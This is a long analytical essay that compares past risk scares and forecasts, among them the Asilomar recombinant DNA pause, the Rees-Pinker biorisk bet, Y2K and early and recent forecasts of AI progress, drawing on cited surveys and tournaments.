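In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to take DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, and put it into the bacterium *E. coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Colleagues asked Berg what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, settled in people's intestines and spread genes that caused cancer. Berg couldn't rule this out,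 so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

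They agreed to resume most experiments and to match the precautions to their best guess at the danger. For riskier work they wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. They also agreed that nobody should yet attempt a few kinds of experiment, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed rules for the scientists it paid.

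Berg's group described possible hazards without predicting disaster or giving odds, and asked for time to find out more. Others were much more alarmed, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who warned in 1976 that nobody could recall a new form of life once it had escaped.

Evidence against the fears soon emerged. NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. Other scientists found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, after decades of being grown in glass dishes, did badly in the human gut. Biologists also learned that bacteria pick up genes from other species in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. The NIH loosened its rules in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no special precautions.

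After the 1976 rules were loosened, thousands of laboratories did work under ordinary conditions that had previously required special ones, and no epidemic followed. The special precautions had therefore been preventing very little, and for most recombinant DNA work the feared disaster was a false alarm. We can't conclude the same about experiments with deadly germs and toxins, because regulators still restrict them and there is no unrestricted group for comparison.

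The participants drew different lessons. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but regretted it within a few years and called the dangers imaginary. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had carried out countless experiments without a reported incident, and that the fear of moving genes between species had largely gone. He was still proud of the meeting, which he thought had won the public's trust. Watson was right about the danger, but he had the benefit of hindsight. The pause held scientists up for about seven months, a reasonable delay for checking whether a new technique might spread cancer.

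It is unclear whether anyone could repeat Asilomar today. Rees (2021) calls it a "seemingly encouraging precedent" in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, a joint essay by the astronomer and the Harvard psychologist. But the two men argue that research is now more global and more commercial, and that nobody can enforce safety rules worldwide any better than they can enforce drug or tax laws.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

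By then Rees and Pinker could not tell who had won their bet. Rees had predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. Bioerror meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead, but not deaths the germ caused indirectly. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

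Rees argued that biotechnology was spreading. He wrote that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophe, and he worried as much about "individual weirdos" as about organised terrorists. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still have the skill to engineer a superbug. He also argued that any extreme kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. The precedents he cited were small. A cult in Oregon poisoned 751 people with salmonella and killed none, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and a leak from a Soviet weapons plant killed 66.

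Pinker's list omits an important case, the 1977 flu pandemic, which killed perhaps 700,000 people. The strain was almost identical to one from the early 1950s, although a virus circulating naturally for that long would have mutated a great deal. Many virologists therefore suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, something close to the event Rees predicted had already happened forty years before Pinker took the bet.

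Covid-19 then caused well over a million casualties within six months. A natural pandemic would not count, so the outcome of the bet depended on whether the virus had jumped from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men thought the question was too open and agreed to wait.

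In 2022 Pinker and Rees agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they borrowed this rule from Metaculus, a forecasting website, because the bet's original wording was too vague to settle. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the leak theory, went through the 11 agencies and expected none of them to endorse it. Most had expressed no view, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker expected to win because silence counted in his favour, but he told Ridley that he now put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak.

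Scientific advisers have mostly leaned the other way. In June 2025 an independent group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the evidence pointed to an animal source. But China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or details of the Wuhan laboratories' work, and all hypotheses remained open (WHO, 2025). Twenty-three of the original 27 advisers later restated their position in *Nature* (reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center, *COVID's origins*). About a fifth of the experts in an anonymous survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought a research accident was more likely than a natural origin.

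Politics has made the dispute worse. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents the leak as the true origin. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's Covid response, now also thinks a leak is most likely. Jha's view is more informative than the White House page because it contradicts his earlier position, but neither supplies the missing data from Wuhan.

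The bet is therefore weak evidence about whether pessimists or optimists are better guides. If one forecaster had given such a disaster a 50 percent chance and another had given it 5 percent, a reader who trusted them equally would start with 50 percent confidence in the pessimist. That confidence should rise to 91 percent if Covid certainly came from a laboratory, and fall to about 34 percent if it certainly didn't. A reader who puts the chance of a leak at 60 percent, as Pinker did, ends up at about 68 percent, and one who puts it at 20 percent ends up at about 46 percent. Counting the bet as either a failed or a successful prophecy means claiming to know where Covid came from.

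Experts today take the risk from engineered pathogens seriously but disagree about its size. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median specialist said 3 percent and the median superforecaster 0.8 percent. They differed by a much larger factor on extinction, which the specialists put at 1 percent and the superforecasters at 0.01 percent. For pandemics in general, the forecasters could use historical data. Several teams worked from a yearly chance of about 0.3 percent that a disease would kill more than 1 percent of the world's people, which comes to a little over 20 percent by 2100.

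Some of these estimates depend on AI. In 2025 the institute asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect this before 2030, but a model had already done it on the relevant test. The specialists also thought that safeguards, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA, could lower the risk to 0.4 percent. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026), in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, is more pessimistic about prevention.

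### The year 2000 problem

The Y2K fault was simpler than biology, and programmers fully understood it. Computer memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so they saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. They expected companies and governments to replace the software long before this mattered, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (February 1999), but many never did.

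A pension program that stores years as two digits correctly calculates in 1999 that someone born in 1935 is 64, by subtracting 35 from 99. In 2000 it subtracts 35 from 00 and gets minus 35. It might then stop, withhold the payment, or pass the wrong age to another program. Software that compares dates also goes wrong, because it treats 00 as earlier than 99. Some of this software failed before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they kept crashing when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000.

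Programmers could fix this by storing all four digits. A cheaper method was to have the software read, for example, 00 to 29 as the 2000s and 30 to 99 as the 1900s. This only postponed the problem, and systems with different cutoff years could misread each other's dates. Either way, somebody had to find every date in millions of lines of old code. A common estimate of the cost was a dollar per line.

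Nobody knew how much Y2K would break, and predictions ranged from trivial to apocalyptic. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, the Utah senator who chaired the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, said he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or trigger a major worldwide recession (quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*). Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent. Gary North, an American writer with a large following among survivalists, expected society to collapse. In its 1999 report, the Senate committee complained that the United States had no national plan to keep critical infrastructure running and that several states were behind with their repairs.

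The world economy grew quickly in 2000 and society did not collapse, so North was wrong and Yardeni's odds look much too high. Bennett had hedged his prediction to fit any outcome.

Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem according to the Commerce Department. Private analysts gave higher figures, including one estimate of $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion. These figures come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The committee also counted hundreds of problems that occurred and called none of them serious. They included late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places, a partial loss of capacity in a spy satellite system, and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

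There were certainly other Y2K incidents. Companies and governments had no reason to advertise their mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad "were simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

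### Countries that prepared late

The best argument that the money was wasted is that those who spent less mostly did fine. Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per head than the United States and had hardly any trouble, although observers had expected them to suffer for it. Many small American firms decided to wait and fix whatever broke, and most of them were fine too. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded in 2005 that most of the world's spending on Y2K had been unproductive or at least misdirected.

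The argument is good because it rests on how the unprepared fared. If the bug had been as dangerous as people said, they should have been in serious trouble. The committee admitted it had been surprised by how well other countries did.

But most of these countries did make repairs, though late. In December 1998, delegates from about 120 countries attended the first United Nations meeting on the subject. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, thought probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. Six months later, more than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, and nearly all of those countries had a serious national programme. The committee thinks observers also underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999.

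Late repairs were cheap because they drew on work that others had already paid for. By 1999 American companies had built tools for finding faulty dates, and much of what they had learned was on the internet. Multinational companies fixed their plants and offices abroad and pushed local suppliers to do the same. Software makers had corrected the standard products they sold everywhere, so a small firm in Milan or Ohio could benefit without knowing about the repairs.

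Countries with fewer computers also risked less disruption. Managers of power stations that could still run by hand put extra staff on duty for the night and switched to manual control if necessary. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which kept the machines working but postponed repairing the fault.

These replies explain a lot, but they are also rather convenient, because each makes the bug look dangerous even where nothing happened, and quiet repairs are hard to count. The people who defended the spending were not neutral either. The Senate committee had spent nearly two years urging everyone to act. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work between governments, described the result as "a uniquely successful experience in international cooperation" in a report that its own steering committee approved.

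The two sides are partly answering different questions. The late starters show that a country could avoid serious trouble with a shorter and cheaper effort once others had done the groundwork. That counts against the last part of the American spending, such as searching for faults in systems that would have been easy to fix after they failed. It doesn't show that everyone could have done nothing, because almost no one could test that. If the American software companies had waited too, the firm in Milan would have had no repaired product to install.

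One part of the scare does look like a false alarm. People feared that the date change would upset embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices, which are much harder to repair than office software. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. After more testing, but before the date arrived, they cut the estimate to 0.001 percent, or 10 failures per million chips instead of at least 20,000. By the end of 1999 most governments were fairly confident that nothing terrible would happen.

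The correction weakens the committee's defence of the spending. The committee judged the effort justified because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the threat was too grave for a smaller effort, and the exaggerated figure for chips dates from the same months. The decision to spend heavily was therefore understandable, but some of the money went on a danger that barely existed. Not all of that money was wasted, since many organisations took the opportunity to replace old systems that they would have had to replace anyway.

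Systems that the repairers missed give the best evidence of what the bug could do. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, estimated the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome, which depends heavily on the mother's age. From January 2000 it got the ages wrong, and about 150 women had received incorrect results by the time staff noticed in May. Four women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome after the hospital told them their risk was low, and two others had abortions as a result of the error. Without the repairs, there would have been many more failures like this one in hospitals, banks and benefit offices, and some would have gone unnoticed for months. That would have been a serious disaster, though far smaller than the collapse Gary North expected.

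## What did the early AI forecasters get wrong?

Early AI forecasts are the sceptic's best evidence against today's timeline forecasts because they concern the same technology. Several founders of the field wrote that machines would match or surpass the human mind within a few decades. Those decades are long over, and the forecasts proved far too optimistic. But many of the founders' colleagues were more cautious, the most famous quotation is probably not genuine, and computers have since done some of what the founders promised for the 1960s.

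### What the founders predicted

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the world now had machines that think, learn and create. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, and both were among the first people to build AI programs. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

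The early forecasters had some evidence. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their examples, which included a program that found proofs in logic, one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and one that designed small electric motors. They also warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess player recalls reading about the chess program behind the forecast and laughing.

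In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted a machine clever enough to design better machines and so set off an "explosion" of progress. In 1959 he guessed that the first useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for the explosion. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in 1994, give or take ten years. The expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

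Good's 1959 guess applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. The date he guessed was wrong, but his hundred-year forecast runs until 2059, so nobody can score it yet.

### How typical these forecasts were

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many early AI predictions to read them in context. The most extreme comes from a 1970 *Life* article by Brad Darrach, who quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, and later called the quotation "made up".

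Darrach's other mistakes make the denial believable. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelt the name of the robot he was writing about. He also wrote that the robot could travel around the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. But we don't know what Minsky expected in 1970. He later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy's range of four to 400 years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, and Minsky's 1967 writing was much bolder.

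Muehlhauser also thinks that Simon's 1960 sentence sounds less extreme in context. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. People have a comparative advantage in the jobs where they are least far behind machines, so they can have one even if machines are better at everything. Simon predicted that people would still have jobs in 1980, but also that machines would be technically able to do those jobs, which turned out to be false.

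The best evidence about the rest of the field is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). The pollsters asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost every survey since, where the median has usually been 30 to 40 years. The poll offered only a few options, so some people who thought 35 years may have rounded up.

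Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, so well over half of these scientists predicted human-level AI too early. Many of them weren't absurdly early, though. If it arrives in 2030, 58 years after they were asked, the median answer will have been eight years too early.

The founders of AI look so foolish partly because people who choose to publish predictions tend to be more optimistic than their peers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 public predictions of human-level AI. The median prediction was 30 years away, and all six made before 1980 were for less than 30 years. Survey forecasts, which include people who would never have volunteered a date, tend to be about a decade later than public statements by similar people. Simon and Minsky were among the most excited AI researchers of the 1960s, so their predictions are a poor guide to what the rest of the field expected.

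The 1972 poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In June of that year, Michie, McCarthy and eight others met at Lake Como to discuss the dangers of their research. Powell (2023) found in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that they postponed any action until machines were more capable, partly because they feared for their funding.

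### Why it took so much longer

Many early AI programs worked by searching through possible moves, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a program has ten options at every step. A five-step puzzle has 100,000 possible sequences, which a computer can check quickly. A twenty-step puzzle has 100 billion billion, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to get through them. So a program could do well on a small demonstration and still be useless on realistic problems.

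People escape the combinatorial explosion by noticing something that makes the search unnecessary. Michie gives the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover it if each covers two adjacent squares. Trying every arrangement takes a very long time. But the two missing squares have the same colour, and every domino covers one white square and one black, so it can't be done. In 1973 nobody knew how to write a program that would come up with that idea by itself.

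Many of the founders also wrongly believed that a program that captured the essence of great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Plenty of brilliant chess players are otherwise unremarkable, which might have made them doubt this. Michie thought people misjudge which tasks are hard because everyone is a "Grandmaster" at walking and handling objects after a lifetime of unnoticed practice. The Apollo spacecraft's computer could get to the Moon and back because programmers had written a routine for every likely situation. A robot sent to the tobacconist's would have had a harder job, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

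Computers were also far too slow. In 1961 Minsky said it remained possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. A 1957 chess program that ran on a 704 took eight minutes per move and examined about 2,400 positions in that time, or five a second. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million a second.

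Deep Blue was 40 million times faster than the machine available forty years earlier. At the same average pace, speed grows only 80-fold in ten years. Even if Simon and Newell had foreseen this growth exactly, a chess program in 1967 would have had to run on a machine about half a million times slower than Deep Blue. Better programs could have made up some of the difference, but they would have had to be extraordinarily good.

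### The AI winters

Governments cut funding before most of these problems were solved. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding for AI fell around the same time.

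By 1973 leading researchers had become much more careful. McCarthy called progress in theory "disappointingly slow" in a memo that year, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He was still sure that machines would eventually do any intellectual task, but wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme likely to produce it by a given time. A decade earlier he had reportedly founded Stanford's AI project with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

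The next boom came from giving programs a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. DENDRAL, an early example, identified chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. One compound in Michie's article had 14.7 million possible structures. The program's knowledge of chemistry and one kind of measurement cut these to 1.3 million, and a second kind of measurement left only one. Companies built hundreds of such "expert systems" in the 1980s, and the computer maker DEC estimated that the one configuring its customers' orders saved it $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

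Researchers at a 1984 meeting worried that inflated expectations would bring on an "AI winter", and they were right. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain and failed outside their specialities, the market shrank, and Japan's project ended without the machines it had promised. This is good evidence that people oversell AI products, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them. Muehlhauser knew of only three published between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on projected growth in computing power, not on expert systems.

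### How the critics did

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known attack on early AI in his 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He argued that people don't think by checking long lists of possibilities against rules. A good chess player sees that one part of the board matters and looks there, and a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. He thought the methods of the day couldn't reproduce this, so the early successes would not lead to general intelligence.

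Dreyfus was right about those methods. Michie soon described the same difficulty with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. If councilmen refuse some women a permit because "they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if the reason is that "they advocated revolution", it means the women. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a program would need to know a good deal about politics to tell who is meant. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

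Computers later overcame many of the limits Dreyfus described. He had mocked the chess programs of the time, and in 1967 one from MIT beat him. Language models, which run on digital computers, have reliably handled sentences like Winograd's since about 2020. They learned this from enormous numbers of examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Muehlhauser notes that when Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant one that used the programming methods of the 1960s. Dreyfus deserves to be read in context as much as Simon does. But anyone who took the title of his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, to describe permanent limits would have been badly wrong.

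Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made better forecasts than either side. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. The neural networks that eventually did both fit this description reasonably well, although they run on fairly ordinary chips. In 1963 he wrote that he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two unless brain science made a breakthrough. He also thought machines that might take over were a long way off.

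John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, told McCarthy and Minsky at the 1961 meeting that he was "not at all converted" by their optimism. When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. He said he was no expert on computers, but he later chaired the committee that reported on machine translation.

Other critics had worse arguments. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that a theorem about the limits of formal logic ruled out machine intelligence. He seems never to have explained why the theorem didn't also rule out human intelligence. The early critics look better than they were because people remember Dreyfus but not Taube.

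Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the early hype if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists. He thinks he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40 hours. Hindsight must make this easier for him to believe, but his guess does suggest that a careful listener in the 1960s could have discounted Simon's dates without any general theory of failed prophecies.

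### How late the predictions were

| Prediction | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Late by 30 years |
| Computer discovers and proves an important theorem (same) | 1967 | Undeniable by 2026 | Late by up to 59 years |
| Critics value a computer's music (same) | 1967 | No agreed date | Probably late |
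| Most psychological theories are programs (same) | 1967 | Never happened | False |
| Machines can do any human work (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Not yet | Missed, still open |
| Machine intelligence explosion (Good, 1962) | 1978 | Not yet | Missed, still open |
| Few areas of intellect beyond machines (Minsky, 1967) | 1990s | Close, but disputed | Missed, perhaps arriving |

The theorem forecast is the most interesting case because for decades it looked like one of the silliest. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but few mathematicians would have called it important. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems already have solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and in November a proof found with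 AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

A strict reader could object that people had stated both of these first, whereas Simon and Newell said the computer would discover the theorem as well as prove it. An AI-generated proof that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026 meets that condition too. Mathematicians had long wanted to know how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers must grow as n increases. Many expected it to grow as n^2, but the proof shows that it grows as n^2.25.

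Chess took 40 years instead of the predicted 10, and an important theorem took 69 if we ignore the Robbins conjecture. Stretching Simon's 1960 forecast by the same factors, four and nearly seven, would move it from 1980 to somewhere between 2040 and 2100. But two events are too few to support such a rule, and they are a biased sample because we can measure a delay only once it has ended.

The psychology forecast failed for another reason. It depended on what psychologists chose to do, and most kept writing their theories in words, much as shoppers rejected Kay's automated grocery stores.

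### Is AI always twenty years away?

Sceptics often joke that AI has been twenty years away since work on it began. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this with 95 dated predictions. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had shown no special skill.

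They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their lives, perhaps in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, for example by using a model or by relying on expert judgment, but they took it to show who was an expert. Good and Ray Kurzweil were each in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the wider conclusion, that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive, survives because the experts disagree so much and so many of their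 predicted dates have passed.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation. "AGI researchers" are people who work explicitly on machines with general, human-like abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
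| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists do have the habit, though the numbers are small. It is much weaker among other AI researchers. If their predictions had been spread evenly over the next fifty years, about 30 percent would have fallen in a given fifteen-year span, and 27 percent did. The table also shows that people who have committed their careers to general AI expect it soonest. That is a reason to trust their dates less, even if they chose the work because they were already optimistic.

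The data have other problems. AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the remaining predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. In the corrected data, later forecasters did not expect a shorter wait for AI than earlier ones, so the expected date kept receding. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the wait it predicted was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the wait to shrink.

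Armstrong and Sotala made a stronger argument when they explained why such dates are hard to set. They distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work, from progress that needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the problem's age was a hint that a proof probably wasn't close, and that any forecast would need very wide error bars. The proof came fourteen years later, so the hint was misleading, but the advice about error bars was good. It applies as much to people who say AI is far away as to people who say it is near.

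We also don't yet know whether "twenty years" was always wrong, as the joke implies. Good was wrong when he said it in 1959, but the median date in AI Impacts' corrected collection falls in the 2030s, so most of the predicted dates have not yet passed.

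## Have recent forecasts of AI progress been too fast or too slow?

Since 2016, researchers have collected forecasts of what AI would achieve within a few years. Many of the forecast dates have already passed, unlike most of those given for human-level AI. Forecasters mostly expected AI to do worse on tests than it did, but predictions that AI would replace workers by a given date have mostly been too early.

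### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives early results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

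Three of these were about the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
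| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by much more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly. If they count as one result of average strength, the ratio falls to about 2.8 to 1.

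Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that didn't happen. People who expect little change do well on such questions, as they do in Caplan's bets, but that expectation was wrong for AI.

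The institute also hoped to learn whose views about long-range dangers deserved more trust. It found no sign that accurate short-range forecasters were more or less worried about the risks to humanity by 2100 than inaccurate ones. But the test had only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, so it could easily have missed a modest link.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace's team asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and was amazed at how accurate they were. The median date was too early for six milestones and too late for six. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. Their one bad miss was the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90 percent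 sure that AI would beat the best human players by 2023.

The 2016 survey looks less impressive now, because the median researcher expected machines to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. AI did so by 2026, at least 40 years early. Alexander could not have counted this error in 2023, since we can't know that a forecast was too late until the event happens.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded them, nine milestones had happened, all before the median predicted date. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers predicted this for 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so thought they had misunderstood the question. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the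 five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by how hard a task feels, so a fairly hard task sounds five to ten years away whatever year it is. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical milestone's predicted date moved back by three years. The researchers' answers about human-level AI were even less stable. In 2016 their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation instead, it was 2138.

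The first of these dates was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in another that Grace's team ran in 2023. Such dates are best treated as a rough measure of researchers' mood.

### Forecasts for prizes and for fun

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a forecasting tournament about AI on Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies, though that could have been chance. Across all the scored questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction.

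Some of those measures had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions drew on a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. As Prieto also notes, paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing. The forecasts weren't very good either, since only about 70 percent of them did better than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over every possible answer.

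By the start of 2025, at least one group was forecasting AI benchmarks well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. They were mainly followers of an AI newsletter and were far more excited about AI than most experts. Half thought machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

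| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
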